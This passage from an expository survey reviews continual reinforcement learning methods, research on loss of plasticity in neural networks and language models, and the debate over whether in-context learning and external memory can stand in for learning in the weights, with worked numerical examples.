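Rusu and colleagues trained columns of a progressive network on up to three Atari games, then added a column for each of 12 other games. They scored each method by the area under its learning curve, as a percentage of the area for a single network trained from scratch. With one earlier game, the median was 112 percent for progressive networks and 110 for fine-tuning a copy of the whole network. With three earlier games, the progressive networks' median rose to 116. A control with a frozen column of random weights scored 95, so the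 benefit came from learned features, not the extra size. The advantage over fine-tuning was small on average, but progressive networks were more consistent, gaining on 8 of the 12 games compared with 5 for fine-tuning. In 3D mazes, their mean was 491 percent but their median was 115, so a few mazes account for most of the average gain. All these figures are based on the average of the best 3 of 25 runs with different settings.

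Freezing the columns also let the researchers see where reuse happens. A network trained on Pong and then on a mirror-image version reused its vision layers and relearned the layers that decide how to move the paddle. Transfer was worst when a new column relied entirely on old visual features and best when it also learned new ones. Rusu and colleagues suggest that the old features may quickly lead the network to a mediocre solution, where learning stalls.

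A recent version tries to control how much each column takes from older ones. *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (Kushawaha, Swikir and Abu-Dakka, 2026) multiplies the signal from each older column by a learned gate between 0 and 1. It also replaces each full block of side connections with the product of two thin blocks. Between layers of 400 units, a full block has 160,000 weights, while two thin blocks joined by, say, 8 units have 6,400 in total. The number of pairs of columns still grows with the square of the number of tasks, but each pair needs far fewer weights.

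On 12 simulated robot tasks, their version succeeded 97.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 90.3 percent for separate networks and 77.4 percent for plain progressive networks. The plain version failed completely on two tasks that separate networks solved in 86 and 91 percent of attempts. Side connections that are always open can evidently hurt performance badly.

### PackNet: many tasks in one network

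*PackNet* (Mallya and Lazebnik, 2017) avoids growing the network by reusing weights that a trained network can do without. After training on a task, it sets the smallest 50 or 75 percent of the weights to zero and briefly retrains the rest to recover the lost accuracy. It then freezes the retrained weights and trains the zeroed ones on the next task.

The paper illustrates this with a block of 25 weights. The program trains all 25 on task 1, then freezes 10 and frees the other 15. For task 2, it trains those 15 while also using the frozen 10, then frees 5 of the 15. For task 3, it trains the last 5 and uses all 25. To perform task 1 again, it switches off every weight except the original 10, which restores the old network exactly.

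The only extra storage is a record of which task each weight is assigned to. With N tasks, this takes at most log₂N bits per weight, or 2 bits for four tasks, compared with the 32 bits of a typical weight.

Mallya and Lazebnik started with a network that recognised 1,000 kinds of object and added birds, cars and flowers. The combined network took up 595 megabytes, against 2,173 for four separate networks. Pruning 75 percent of the weights raised the error on the original objects from 28.4 to 30.9 percent, and adding the new tasks did not raise it further. Learning without Forgetting raised the same error to 39.2 percent. Errors on the new tasks were slightly higher than with separate networks. On birds, for example, the error was 25.0 percent, against 22.6 percent for a separate network.

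This is strong evidence about retention, but it shows much less about reuse, because the separate networks in the comparison also began from the object-recognition network and so had the same head start. PackNet also does not select which weights a new task reuses, since every frozen weight stays active whether or not it helps.

The network also runs out of free weights. If 75 percent of the weights trained on each task are freed for the next, less than 6 percent remain free after ten tasks. If 50 percent are freed, only about 0.1 percent remain. This may be why PackNet scored zero on 7 of the 12 robot tasks in the comparison by Kushawaha and colleagues.

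### Modulating masks: one random network and a mask for each task

In the mask method, the network's weights are set at random and never change. The network learns which of them to use. Large random networks contain so many subnetworks that some perform well, and earlier researchers had found such subnetworks for classifying images. Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning.

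Every weight has a score for each task. If the score is above zero, the mask is 1 at that position and the weight is used; otherwise the mask is 0 and the weight is left out. Training adjusts the scores. The jump from 0 to 1 has no usable slope, so the program ignores it when computing gradients. The learner saves one mask per task, and loading an old mask restores the old behaviour exactly.

Masks trained independently share nothing, so at this stage the method is only a compact form of separate networks. To reuse knowledge, the learner builds the scores for a new task as a weighted sum of the old scores and a fresh random set:

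S_new = b_new S_fresh + Σ b_i S_i

The coefficients b are positive and add up to 1, and each layer of the network has its own set. Training adjusts the new scores and the coefficients but keeps the old scores fixed. After training, the program computes the sum and stores the result as a single mask, which no longer depends on the others.

Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues tried two ways of setting the starting coefficients. One gives all masks equal shares. The other, which they call balanced, gives half to the new mask and divides the rest equally among the old ones. The two are identical on the second task because there is only one old mask. On the third task, the first method gives each mask 1/3, while the balanced method gives the new mask 1/2 and each old one 1/4.

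Suppose one particular weight has a score of 0.9 for task 1, −0.3 for task 2 and −0.4 in the fresh set. Then its starting score for task 3 is:

Equal shares: (−0.4 + 0.9 − 0.3) / 3 = 0.07, so the weight is on.

Balanced: 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.25 × (−0.3) = −0.05, so the weight is off.

Under equal shares, the strong vote from task 1 determines the result. The difference between the two rules grows with the number of tasks. On an eleventh task, the fresh mask starts with about 9 percent of the weight under equal shares and half under the balanced rule.

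This affects how the agent explores. Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues looked at the action probabilities at the start of a new navigation task. With equal shares, the agent followed an average of its old policies, which was right at most steps but gave high probability to the wrong action at turns where the new task differed. The balanced agent spread its probabilities more evenly, so it was more likely to try something else. It had better forward transfer on eight navigation tasks (0.67 against 0.46) and on ten grid mazes (0.27 against −0.25), where equal shares slowed learning. The equal-shares agent did better in a sequence where the tasks became steadily harder and rewards very rare, and it was the only variant to learn every task in that sequence. On robot tasks, both had negative transfer.

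It is less clear whether the method picks out relevant skills. In the navigation and maze tasks, the coefficients were still nearly equal after training. Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues take this to mean that all the old masks were equally useful. But under equal shares the coefficients start out equal, so training may have barely changed them. On the robot tasks, the coefficients did become uneven.

MOSAIC-LL, a method in *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (2026), uses an explicit rule to select old masks. It selects a mask only if the old task is similar enough to the new one and the agent's success rate on the old task is higher than its current rate on the new one.

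### Neural modules: assembling a network from parts

The methods so far store a whole solution for each task. *Modular Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neural Composition* (Mendez, van Seijen and Eaton, 2022) stores parts of solutions. In one of its test worlds, an agent has to reach a target of one of four colours, past one of four kinds of object, with one of four sets of controls (in one set, the "turn left" command moves the agent forward). That makes 64 tasks. The agent has four small networks, or modules, for each of these three parts of the problem. A policy is a chain of three modules, one of each type, each passing its output to the next. An agent that has learned to reach red targets with one set of controls and green targets with another should be able to reach red targets with the second set.

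Learning a new task takes three stages:

1. The agent tries every combination of existing modules on the task and keeps the one that earns the most reward.
2. It copies those modules and trains the copies on the task by ordinary reinforcement learning, so early blunders cannot damage the shared originals.
3. It updates the originals, using recorded experience from the new task mixed with replay from earlier ones.

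On the 64 tasks, the agent learned faster than separate networks and forgot nothing. It used 86,350 trainable weights, compared with 1,080,320 for the separate networks. Its modules also improved with experience, and later combinations of them worked better before any further training. In a harder test with 48 simulated robot tasks, the agent again learned faster than separate networks. However, the third stage lowered its performance, and training on later tasks only partly restored it.

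A system that combines modules can grow much more slowly than one that adds a network for each task. With four alternatives at each stage, d stages need 4d modules and give 4^d chains, so 12 modules serve 64 tasks and 20 would serve 1,024. As Mendez and Eaton point out, the number of modules need only grow with the logarithm of the number of tasks. This slower growth depends on tasks that divide into interchangeable parts. Mendez and colleagues designed their tasks to divide this way, and they also specified which part of the input each type of module should receive.

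The same growth in combinations makes the search in stage 1 harder. Trying 64 combinations is easy, but ten alternatives at each of five stages would give 100,000. Mendez and colleagues acknowledge that larger problems would need some way to narrow the search.

### Options: skills that last for several steps

All the modules in such a chain run at every time step. Another way to combine skills is to run them one after another. In reinforcement learning, the standard formulation of this is the option, which Richard Sutton and colleagues set out in 1999. An option consists of the states in which it can start, a policy to follow, and a rule for when to stop. An upper-level policy chooses an option, then chooses again when that option finishes. Researchers call such arrangements hierarchical reinforcement learning.

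If option o starts in state s, runs for k steps and ends in state s′, the upper level learns its value as

Q(s, o) = expected value of [ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(k−1) r_k + γ^k max Q(s′, o′) ]

where r₁ to r_k are the rewards along the way, γ is the discount factor, and the last term is the value of the best option o′ available next. The upper level therefore treats a skill of 50 steps as a single decision, and in a task of 200 steps, news of a reward at the end has only four decisions to travel back through.

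An option is useful only if it ends in a state from which the next one can start. *Learning New Tasks via Reusable Skills* (2026) describes a robot that builds up skills from demonstrations and also learns to adapt the transitions between them. Other methods store skills as programs that a robot can call, as in *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026).

How to learn the skills remains unsettled. *Skill Composition for Legged Robot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes researchers for often combining skills with whatever mechanism is available. It asks how to train the skills and their combination so that the result matches a policy trained on the whole task while the skills remain usable elsewhere. These aims can conflict, because a skill tuned to one sequence may fit others less well.

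### Self-composing policies

Malagón, Ceberio and Lozano (2024), in *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning*, went back to progressive networks and changed what the new network receives from the old ones. In their design, CompoNet, each new module sees only the actions that the earlier policies recommend in the current state, and none of their inner layers. It has three parts:

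- One attention mechanism compares the current state with the recommendations, gives each old policy a share, and computes the weighted average as a tentative answer.
- Another gathers whatever information from the old policies and the tentative answer may help with the decision.
- A small internal policy uses this information and the state to compute a correction, which the module adds to the tentative answer.

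Suppose two old policies assign probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8) to two actions, and their shares are 0.75 and 0.25. The tentative answer is then (0.725, 0.275). If the internal policy has learned a correction of (−0.4, +0.4), the module's output is (0.325, 0.675). A correction of zero would leave the tentative answer unchanged, but this one is large enough to make the second action more likely than the first.

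Malagón and colleagues tested both extremes on versions of the game Space Invaders. When one of five old policies already solved the task and the others acted at random, the module came to focus its attention on the good policy and learned quickly. When all the old policies were random, it relied on its internal policy instead and learned about as fast as a network trained from scratch.

Because recommendations are short lists, each module has about the same number of weights however many modules came before it, so the total number of weights grows in proportion to the number of tasks. In theory, running time still grows with the square of the number of tasks, but Malagón and colleagues saw no such growth in practice with up to 300 tasks.

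In ten versions of Space Invaders, CompoNet's forward transfer was 0.74, while a learner that fine-tuned its latest network and kept a copy after each task reached 0.73. In seven versions of Freeway, another game, the figures were 0.80 and 0.64. Progressive networks reached only 0.10 on Space Invaders and 0.30 on Freeway. On robot tasks, CompoNet did about as well as learning from scratch. When the tasks are variations on one game, attending to many earlier policies is therefore only sometimes better than fine-tuning the latest one.

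| Method | What it stores | How it reuses it | How memory grows | Must something identify the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy and fine-tune | One policy per task | The new policy starts as a copy | In proportion to tasks | Yes |
| Progressive networks | One frozen column per task | Side connections carry old features | With the square of the number of tasks | Yes |
| PackNet | One network and a record of which task claimed each weight | Every frozen weight stays in use | Very slowly, until free weights run out | Yes |
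| Modulating masks | One random network and a mask per task | The new mask starts as a weighted sum | In proportion to tasks | Yes |
| Neural modules | Shared modules, each task's combination, and replay data | The agent chains existing modules | Modules stay fixed in number; replay data grow | Yes |
| Options | One policy per skill, with start and stop rules | An upper-level policy runs skills in turn | In proportion to skills | The upper level must know the goal |
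| Self-composing policies | One frozen module per task | Attention averages old recommendations | In proportion to tasks | Yes |

### Does storage defeat the purpose?

A learner that adds something for every task will eventually run out of memory, however much it has. Meinert and colleagues add that a learner needs a way to reclaim capacity when resources run short.

One reply is that the additions can be tiny. A mask of zeros and ones takes one bit per weight, so 32 masks take up as much space as one network with 32-bit weights. Such masks work less well for robots, however. Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues found that they failed when actions were continuous quantities, and had to keep the value of each positive score instead of replacing it with a one. The resulting mask can take up nearly as much space as a separate network.

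They also suggest capping the number of masks. Once the learner has, say, 50 masks, it could learn each new task as a mixture of those alone. In a network with five layers, each new task would then require 250 coefficients. The risk is that later tasks require something the learner did not learn from the first 50.

*Progress & Compress* (2018) avoids growth by keeping only two networks, an active column and a knowledge base. The active column learns the current task with side connections from the knowledge base, and the method then compresses the result into the knowledge base before the next task. But compression brings back the problem of overwriting. When Mendez and colleagues tested the method on their 64 tasks, it learned new tasks quickly but catastrophically forgot old ones.

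Rusu and colleagues observed that each added column used less of its capacity than the one before, which suggests that later columns could be smaller or be pruned. Malagón and colleagues object that methods that prune old modules, or add new ones only when necessary, save memory but reduce plasticity.

The computation needed to use a large store of skills may matter more than the space needed to keep it. Mendez and Eaton point out that storage may be cheap, but using everything stored takes computation in proportion to the amount. A library of a thousand policies does little to help a robot that has to try them one by one. Zentner and colleagues found that picking old policies at random worked but was inefficient. When the policies to transfer were chosen well, the learner needed far less experience than training from scratch.

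Most of these methods also need a task label to load the right column or mask. *Separating the what and how of compositional computation* (Shan, 2025) uses one system to infer from the data which computation a task needs and another to carry it out, with components that later tasks can share. Kushawaha and colleagues attach a short description to each robot skill and use a language model to match these descriptions to instructions in plain English. In a test, they withheld the skill for opening a drawer and gave an instruction that included opening one. The model first tried the skills for opening a door and for reaching, and when both failed, the system trained a new column.

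## The view that a system must never stop learning, and what happens to networks that try

Methods that store skills usually stop training each skill once the agent has learned it. For example, a progressive network freezes its finished columns, and a saved mask never changes. Richard Sutton and colleagues at the University of Alberta think learning should never stop. They argue that the world is far more complicated than anything an agent can represent, so an agent does best if it keeps adapting to whatever part of the world it is in.

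Sutton and Khurram Javed named this idea the big world hypothesis in 2024. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, apply it to reinforcement learning in commercial products. Developers usually train a policy, freeze it and release it, then train it again when its performance drops too far. Behdin and colleagues call this "train-then-fix" and give several reasons a frozen policy goes out of date. Its own actions change its surroundings, for example when a recommendation system shifts its users' tastes. The surroundings also change for other reasons, such as wear in a robot's joints. People change what they want from the system, and situations arise that never came up in training.

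The argument does not apply to a program that has solved checkers, which has nothing left to learn, or to a system that gets no trustworthy reward to learn from after release. Using a larger network may not remove the need to keep learning. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* describes a setting in which an agent of any size remains limited because it is part of its environment.

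### A definition of continual reinforcement learning

In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) define a reinforcement learning problem as continual if "the best agents never stop learning". They start with a set of fixed behaviours, called a basis, which might contain every policy that a particular network can compute, one for each setting of its weights. A learning rule chooses a member of the basis after each new experience. An agent has stopped learning if, from some point on, it behaves like one member forever. The problem is continual if every best-performing agent keeps switching between members.

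Abel and colleagues use the example of a grid world with ten versions, each with its own walls and rewards. At every step, the world has a one in a thousand chance of changing to another version, and the agent cannot see which one it is in. A policy that is ideal in one version is wrong in the next, so no fixed policy can be best. They compared two forms of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state. One kept its step size at 0.1, while the other gradually reduced it to zero and so stopped learning. Over 250 runs, the agent that kept learning earned more reward on average, a result they call unsurprising.

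Whether a problem counts as continual depends on the choice of basis. Suppose the best action is A on weekdays and B at weekends. If the basis contains only "always A" and "always B", the best agent switches between them forever and counts as a continual learner. If the basis also contains "A on weekdays, B at weekends", an agent can settle on that rule and stop. Abel and colleagues accept this but reply that in practice the available hardware and the network's design determine the basis. By the same reasoning, a language model with frozen weights could count as a continual learner if its behaviour keeps changing with the text it reads. Behdin and colleagues allow this in principle but consider it an open question whether a limited input is enough for this.

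### Learning on the job

Behdin and colleagues point to products that already learn after release. Cursor Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its developers record which suggestions users accept, update the policy and release a new version every 1.5 to 2 hours. As a result, the system made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a system that matches drivers with passengers and learns from the outcomes as they come in. Every match moves a driver somewhere else, which changes the options for later matches. The system brought in more than $30 million in additional revenue a year.

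These cases show that learning after release can be beneficial, but they do not isolate the benefit of never stopping. Cursor's figures do not separate the effect of training on users' choices from the effect of doing so frequently. Its cycle could also be described as very fast retraining. Behdin and colleagues agree that retraining can be a form of continual learning, but they object that people, rather than the agent, usually decide when to do it.

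The AI podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a similar case in June 2025 by comparing language models with new hires. New employees become valuable largely by learning from their mistakes and picking up how their workplace operates. A language model may start out knowing more than any recruit, but it remains a novice at the job if it cannot learn there. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Patel called this a "huge huge problem" and did not expect a solution within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, agreed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August that there was some evidence the problem was easier than it seems, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Meinert and colleagues know of no published evaluation in which one agent has all ten of the properties they want from a continual reinforcement learner. Their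 list is demanding, and a system could be very useful at work without having all ten.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares a frozen language model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who remembers the distant past but cannot form new memories. Both can manage with saved notes, but have to reread them each time.

To define artificial general intelligence, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) took a list of human mental abilities from a century of research on intelligence tests and rated AI models on each. According to *Continual Learning* (Henning, 2025), the models of that time scored effectively zero on storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues treated saved notes and document retrieval as workarounds, so the rating measures the model itself rather than a product built around it. Henning also distinguishes memory from learning. A home robot needs memory to know which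 plants it watered last week, but a continual learner would also use that experience to get better at the job.

### How networks lose their plasticity

An agent can keep learning only if its network can. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), a study from Sutton's group, tested standard networks for much longer than usual and found that they gradually became worse at learning.

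One test used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each task was to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, after training on 600 pictures of each. Pairing the 1,000 kinds of object gave about half a million possible tasks, and their average difficulty stayed the same throughout. The networks classified up to 88 percent of test pictures correctly in the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, their accuracy was close to or below that of a linear network, which has no hidden layers for learning features.

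Another test ruled out forgetting as the explanation, because the network kept training on all the old pictures as new ones arrived. It learned to recognise five kinds of object, then ten, and so on up to 100. Up to 40 kinds, its earlier training helped, making it more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same pictures. After that it fell behind, and at 100 kinds its accuracy was 5 percent lower.

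In reinforcement learning, loss of plasticity occurred even when the task stayed the same. A simulated ant-like robot learned to walk with PPO, a widely used algorithm. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing in every episode. Researchers typically end such experiments at 3 million steps, too early to see the collapse. Dohare and colleagues attribute it to both forgetting and loss of plasticity, since the robot lost a good way of walking and then could not learn one again.

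### What changes inside the network

A network starts its first task with small random weights, but it starts each later task with weights that suit the previous one, which may be a worse starting point. To find out what had changed, Dohare and colleagues trained networks on 800 permuted-digit tasks, each with its own shuffle of the pixels.

In many networks, a unit outputs zero whenever its total input is negative. If that happens for every example, the gradient for its incoming weights is also zero, so training no longer changes them and the unit is called dead. After 800 tasks, up to 25 percent of the units were dead.

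The weights also grew. Large weights can make the curvature of the loss much greater in some directions than in others. Training steps must then be small to avoid overshooting in the sharply curved directions, so they make little progress in the others.

Finally, the units came to duplicate one another. To measure this, the experimenters recorded the outputs of a layer's units for 2,000 examples and broke the resulting table into independent patterns, each with a certain strength. If p_k is the share of the total strength that belongs to pattern k, then:

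effective rank = exp( −Σ p_k log p_k )

Four equally strong patterns give an effective rank of 4. If one pattern has 97 percent of the strength and three others have 1 percent each, the effective rank is about 1.2. A layer like the second may have been enough for the last task, but it has few strong patterns to use in learning the next one.

### Continual backpropagation

Backpropagation is the standard way to compute a network's gradients. Dohare and colleagues proposed a variant, continual backpropagation, that keeps replacing a few little-used units with new random ones. At each training step, the program does the following in every hidden layer:

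1. It makes the usual gradient update and adds 1 to the age of each unit.
2. It updates each unit's utility, u, from the unit's output h and its outgoing weights w: u ← 0.99u + 0.01 |h| Σ|w|.
3. It counts the units older than a set age, multiplies that number by a small replacement rate, and adds the result to a running total.
4. When the total exceeds 1, it takes the old enough unit with the lowest utility and gives it new random incoming weights. It sets the unit's outgoing weights, utility and age to zero, and subtracts 1 from the total.

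A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.4, −0.5 and 0.1 contributes 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5. Another with an output of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.01, −0.02 and 0.01 contributes only 2 × 0.04 = 0.08. The program would therefore replace the second unit, even though it is more active.

A new unit does not change the network's output at first because its outgoing weights are zero. Its utility also starts at zero, so without the age limit the program might immediately replace it again. With 512 units and a replacement rate of 0.00001, the program replaces only about one unit every 200 steps.

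On the ImageNet pairs, continual backpropagation maintained plasticity for all 5,000 tasks tested. On the last task, the network trained this way reached its best accuracy after ten passes over the data, while a new network needed about 125. Both ended with nearly the same accuracy, so earlier learning mainly saved time. On the 100 kinds of object, the method removed the loss of plasticity entirely. The walking robot also kept improving, with the help of a mild penalty on large weights.

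Dohare and colleagues compared it with existing techniques on permuted digits. L2 regularisation, which is closely related to weight decay, pulls every weight toward zero. Shrink and Perturb does the same and adds a little random noise. Adam is an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. Dropout switches off random units during training.

| Method | Dead units | Size of weights | Effective rank | Loss of plasticity |
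|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Up to 25 percent | Grows | Falls | Substantial |
| L2 regularisation | Keep increasing | Stops growing | Falls | Reduced |
| Shrink and Perturb | Fewer, but still many | Stops growing | Lower than in ordinary training | Almost none |
| Adam | About 60 percent | Grows | Falls sharply | Catastrophic |
| Dropout | Like ordinary training | Like ordinary training | Like ordinary training | Worse than ordinary training |
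| Continual backpropagation | Almost none | Stops growing | Stays high | None |

The three changes do not fully explain the loss of plasticity. Networks trained with dropout lost more plasticity than those trained ordinarily, even though their measurements were similar, and networks trained with Shrink and Perturb lost almost none despite a lower effective rank. Continual backpropagation also does not prevent forgetting. It measures a unit's usefulness only on current data, so it may replace a unit that is needed only for an older task.

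### Do common techniques or gradual change solve the problem?

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that widely used techniques already reduce loss of plasticity substantially, naming weight decay and layer normalisation, which rescales the outputs within each layer to a standard range. The results for both are mixed. On permuted digits, a related form of normalisation raised accuracy at first but lowered it in later tasks. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) trained a small network with layer normalisation to memorise random labels for pictures of digits, with new labels for each task. Its accuracy fell from 100 percent to chance within 50 tasks. L2 regularisation did not help, though it kept a larger network's accuracy almost perfect on more complex pictures.

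Liu and Mou suspected that the tests exaggerate the problem by switching tasks abruptly. They made the switch gradual by moving each picture's target from its old label to an even spread over all labels, and then to its new label. With abrupt changes, accuracy dropped significantly after 20 tasks. When each step covered 2 percent of the transition, accuracy stayed nearly perfect, and larger steps gave results in between.

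Their explanation is that a small change in the task moves the nearest low point of the loss only slightly, so gradient descent can follow it. An abrupt change may leave the weights near a poor low point, where they get stuck. Liu and Mou prove that the weights can follow the low point as it moves if each change is small enough and the loss is bowl-shaped around it.

Dohare and colleagues changed the inputs gradually in one experiment, flipping one slowly changing input at a time, but the networks still lost plasticity with all six types of unit they tried. Those networks had only five hidden units, too few to represent the full solution, whereas Liu and Mou's network could memorise each early task completely. Dohare and colleagues' experiment is therefore closer to the big world that the Alberta group describes. Some real changes are also abrupt, as when a robot moves to a new environment.

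### Tests on language models

Hernandez-Garcia, one of the researchers behind the 2024 experiments, later tested language models at the company Zyphra with Figliolia and Millidge. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes how they trained eight GPT-style models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting the weights that represent individual tokens (words or pieces of words). All used layer normalisation and weight decay. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then 5 billion of Chinese, and so on through eight languages, before starting again with new text. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, a ninth language, measured how quickly its loss fell, and then discarded the copy.

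Every model eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest declined after the first cycle, and the model with 83 million weights after the seventh. The larger models improved first, as knowledge of other languages helped. For the largest, the area under the loss curve shrank by more than 1.5 percent before it began to grow. These are small changes compared with the collapses in the earlier experiments, and Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues had to smooth the results to find where the decline began. They fitted this formula to the starting points:

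T = 0.000013 × P^0.83

Here P is the number of weights and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. Doubling a model's size multiplies the number of tokens before the decline by about 1.8, so the returns to scale diminish. For a model with a billion weights, the formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens. This fits a 2025 result from Springer and colleagues, who found that models of that size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens. For a model with 100 billion weights, the formula predicts a decline after about 80 trillion tokens, but such a model would be more than 300 times larger than any in the experiment.

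The three smallest models also lost plasticity when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt switches between languages were not necessary for the loss. It took 475 billion tokens of mixed training for the model with 27 million weights to become worse at learning Vietnamese than it had been at the first test, compared with 320 billion when the languages came in turn.

The cause remains unclear. In the model with 53 million weights, more than 95 percent of the units in one layer became almost inactive. But the model with 12 million weights had no increase in inactive units after the fifth cycle, even though its ability to learn kept declining. Growth in the weights did not consistently match that decline either.

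Language models keep learning through several stages of training, so their plasticity cannot disappear quickly. But those stages involve only a few changes of task, and Dohare and colleagues expect little loss of plasticity over so few changes. The success of current training therefore does not show that a network could keep learning for years.

### Safety checks on a system that keeps changing

If a system's weights keep changing after release, the version in use is no longer the one its developers tested. Transformer quotes the computer scientist Yejin Choi as warning in early 2026 that "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore". It adds that if every piece of user feedback changed a model's weights, malicious users could easily teach it to be racist. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that some technical alignment research, which aims to make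 AI systems pursue the goals people intend, also assumes frozen weights. Behdin and colleagues argue that a frozen policy can also become unsafe as the world changes around it. They recommend testing throughout a system's use and keeping a fallback policy ready. Lyft, for instance, alternated between policies in live use to compare their effects before introducing its system everywhere. Such monitoring can catch a harmful change only after it has reached some users, so developers would also need to test each update before release, which becomes harder as updates become more frequent.

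## The view that pretraining and external memory are enough

If developers freeze a model's weights at release, the version they tested stays in use, but anything the system learns afterwards has to be stored outside the weights. Some researchers think this is only a small disadvantage. They believe that one very broad training run gives a model most of the knowledge it will ever reuse, and that it can learn anything new from the text in its input, which can include notes saved from earlier tasks.

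In a February 2026 interview with Patel, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that large-scale training and in-context learning "may just be enough" to produce what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, though he wasn't sure. Anthropic was also working on models that learn on the job, and he saw a good chance of success within a year or two, but he expected to make most of the progress toward that goal without them. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argued in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that the ability Patel describes doesn't matter for the path AI progress is on. Transformer quotes Lambert's prediction that further scaling will give "something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". It also quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's weaker claim that models would transform the world even if they never gained this ability.

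### Learning from the context window

A language model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can process at once. OpenAI's GPT-3 showed in 2020 that a model could learn a task from examples in that window. If a user lists a shop's product codes as "oak table, OT" and "pine chair, PC" and then asks for the code for a walnut desk, a capable model answers "WD", although nobody trained it on that shop's codes. The model's output depends on both its weights and the text it reads, so new text can change its answers without changing its weights.

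Amodei describes in-context learning as a somewhat weaker and shorter-lived form of learning on the job. But a context window can hold a million tokens, which a person would need days or weeks to read. A new programmer might take six months to understand a company's code, whereas a model can read the code at the start of a task. According to Amodei, few people complain that Anthropic's coding agent lacks a year's experience at their company.

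Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code is a written record of past work. He employs video editors, who spend months learning his tastes and what his audience likes. He said that language models might do a seven-out-of-ten job of choosing clips from a transcript, but he had no way to help them improve as he would an employee. Amodei answered that a future system could study Patel's earlier interviews, the history of edits and the reactions online, and could question his staff. He guessed that this was one to three years away. They disagree largely about how much of an experienced worker's knowledge is or could be written down.

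### Discoveries without lasting learning

a16z's *Why we need continual learning*, an investment firm's essay, describes a growing belief that in-context learning works only when the answer, or pieces of it, already exist somewhere. On that view, genuine discoveries such as new mathematics need something more. The autumn of 2026 was a severe test of this claim. On October 6, OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts, each of which solved a well-known open problem, as Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, recounts. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, which he had found by working with the company's AI, Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that it ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer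 can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day.

AI reached these results before anyone had shown that deployed models could carry lasting learning from one task to the next, as a mathematician does. Häggström attributes the Riemann proof to patient prompting of an unreleased model. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, objects that the model did not work alone, because Alpöge guided it over several months. Alpöge may therefore have supplied much of the continuity that the model lacked.

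Mathematics also suits current systems better than video editing does. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods to carry over to "anything you can definitely test". The proofs are strong evidence against the claim that discovery requires lasting learning, but weaker evidence about jobs in which success depends on one employer's unwritten preferences.

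### Two places to store what a system learns

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, uses one formula for learning in the weights and learning outside them:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θₙ is the weights after n updates, sₙ is everything the system has stored outside the weights, and eₙ is the experience available for the next update. The rule Uₙ turns these into new weights and a new stored state. Older methods fit the same formula. In replay, s is the buffer, and in elastic weight consolidation it is the old weights and importance estimates.

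For an agent with a frozen language model, the formula becomes:

Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ) = (θₙ, sₙ₊₁)

The weights don't change; only the stored state s does. That state belongs to the harness, the program that runs the model, carries out its actions and puts selected parts of s into its context. If the harness selects nothing, the agent behaves exactly as it did before it had stored anything.

People can read, correct or delete a note in external memory, none of which is easy once training has spread the same information across billions of weights. A company can also serve many customers with one set of weights and a separate store for each. When a better model comes out, it can use the old notes, whereas elastic weight consolidation's importance estimates would not apply to a different network.

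### How an agent writes, finds and revises its notes

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a memory should be judged by whether it improves an agent's later actions, as well as by whether it returns stored facts. The paper distinguishes three kinds of entry: records of particular events, such as an agent's past cases; general facts; and procedures, such as an agent's skills.

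An agent first decides what to keep, because the useful parts of a complete log would soon be hard to find. *When Memories Get Good*, a 2026 essay, proposes that the agent write short notes and longer documentation after each task. The notes, such as "this company prefers German", stay in the context window permanently. The documentation goes on disk, and the notes include its location. Writing good notes is hard because the model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy of itself would not.

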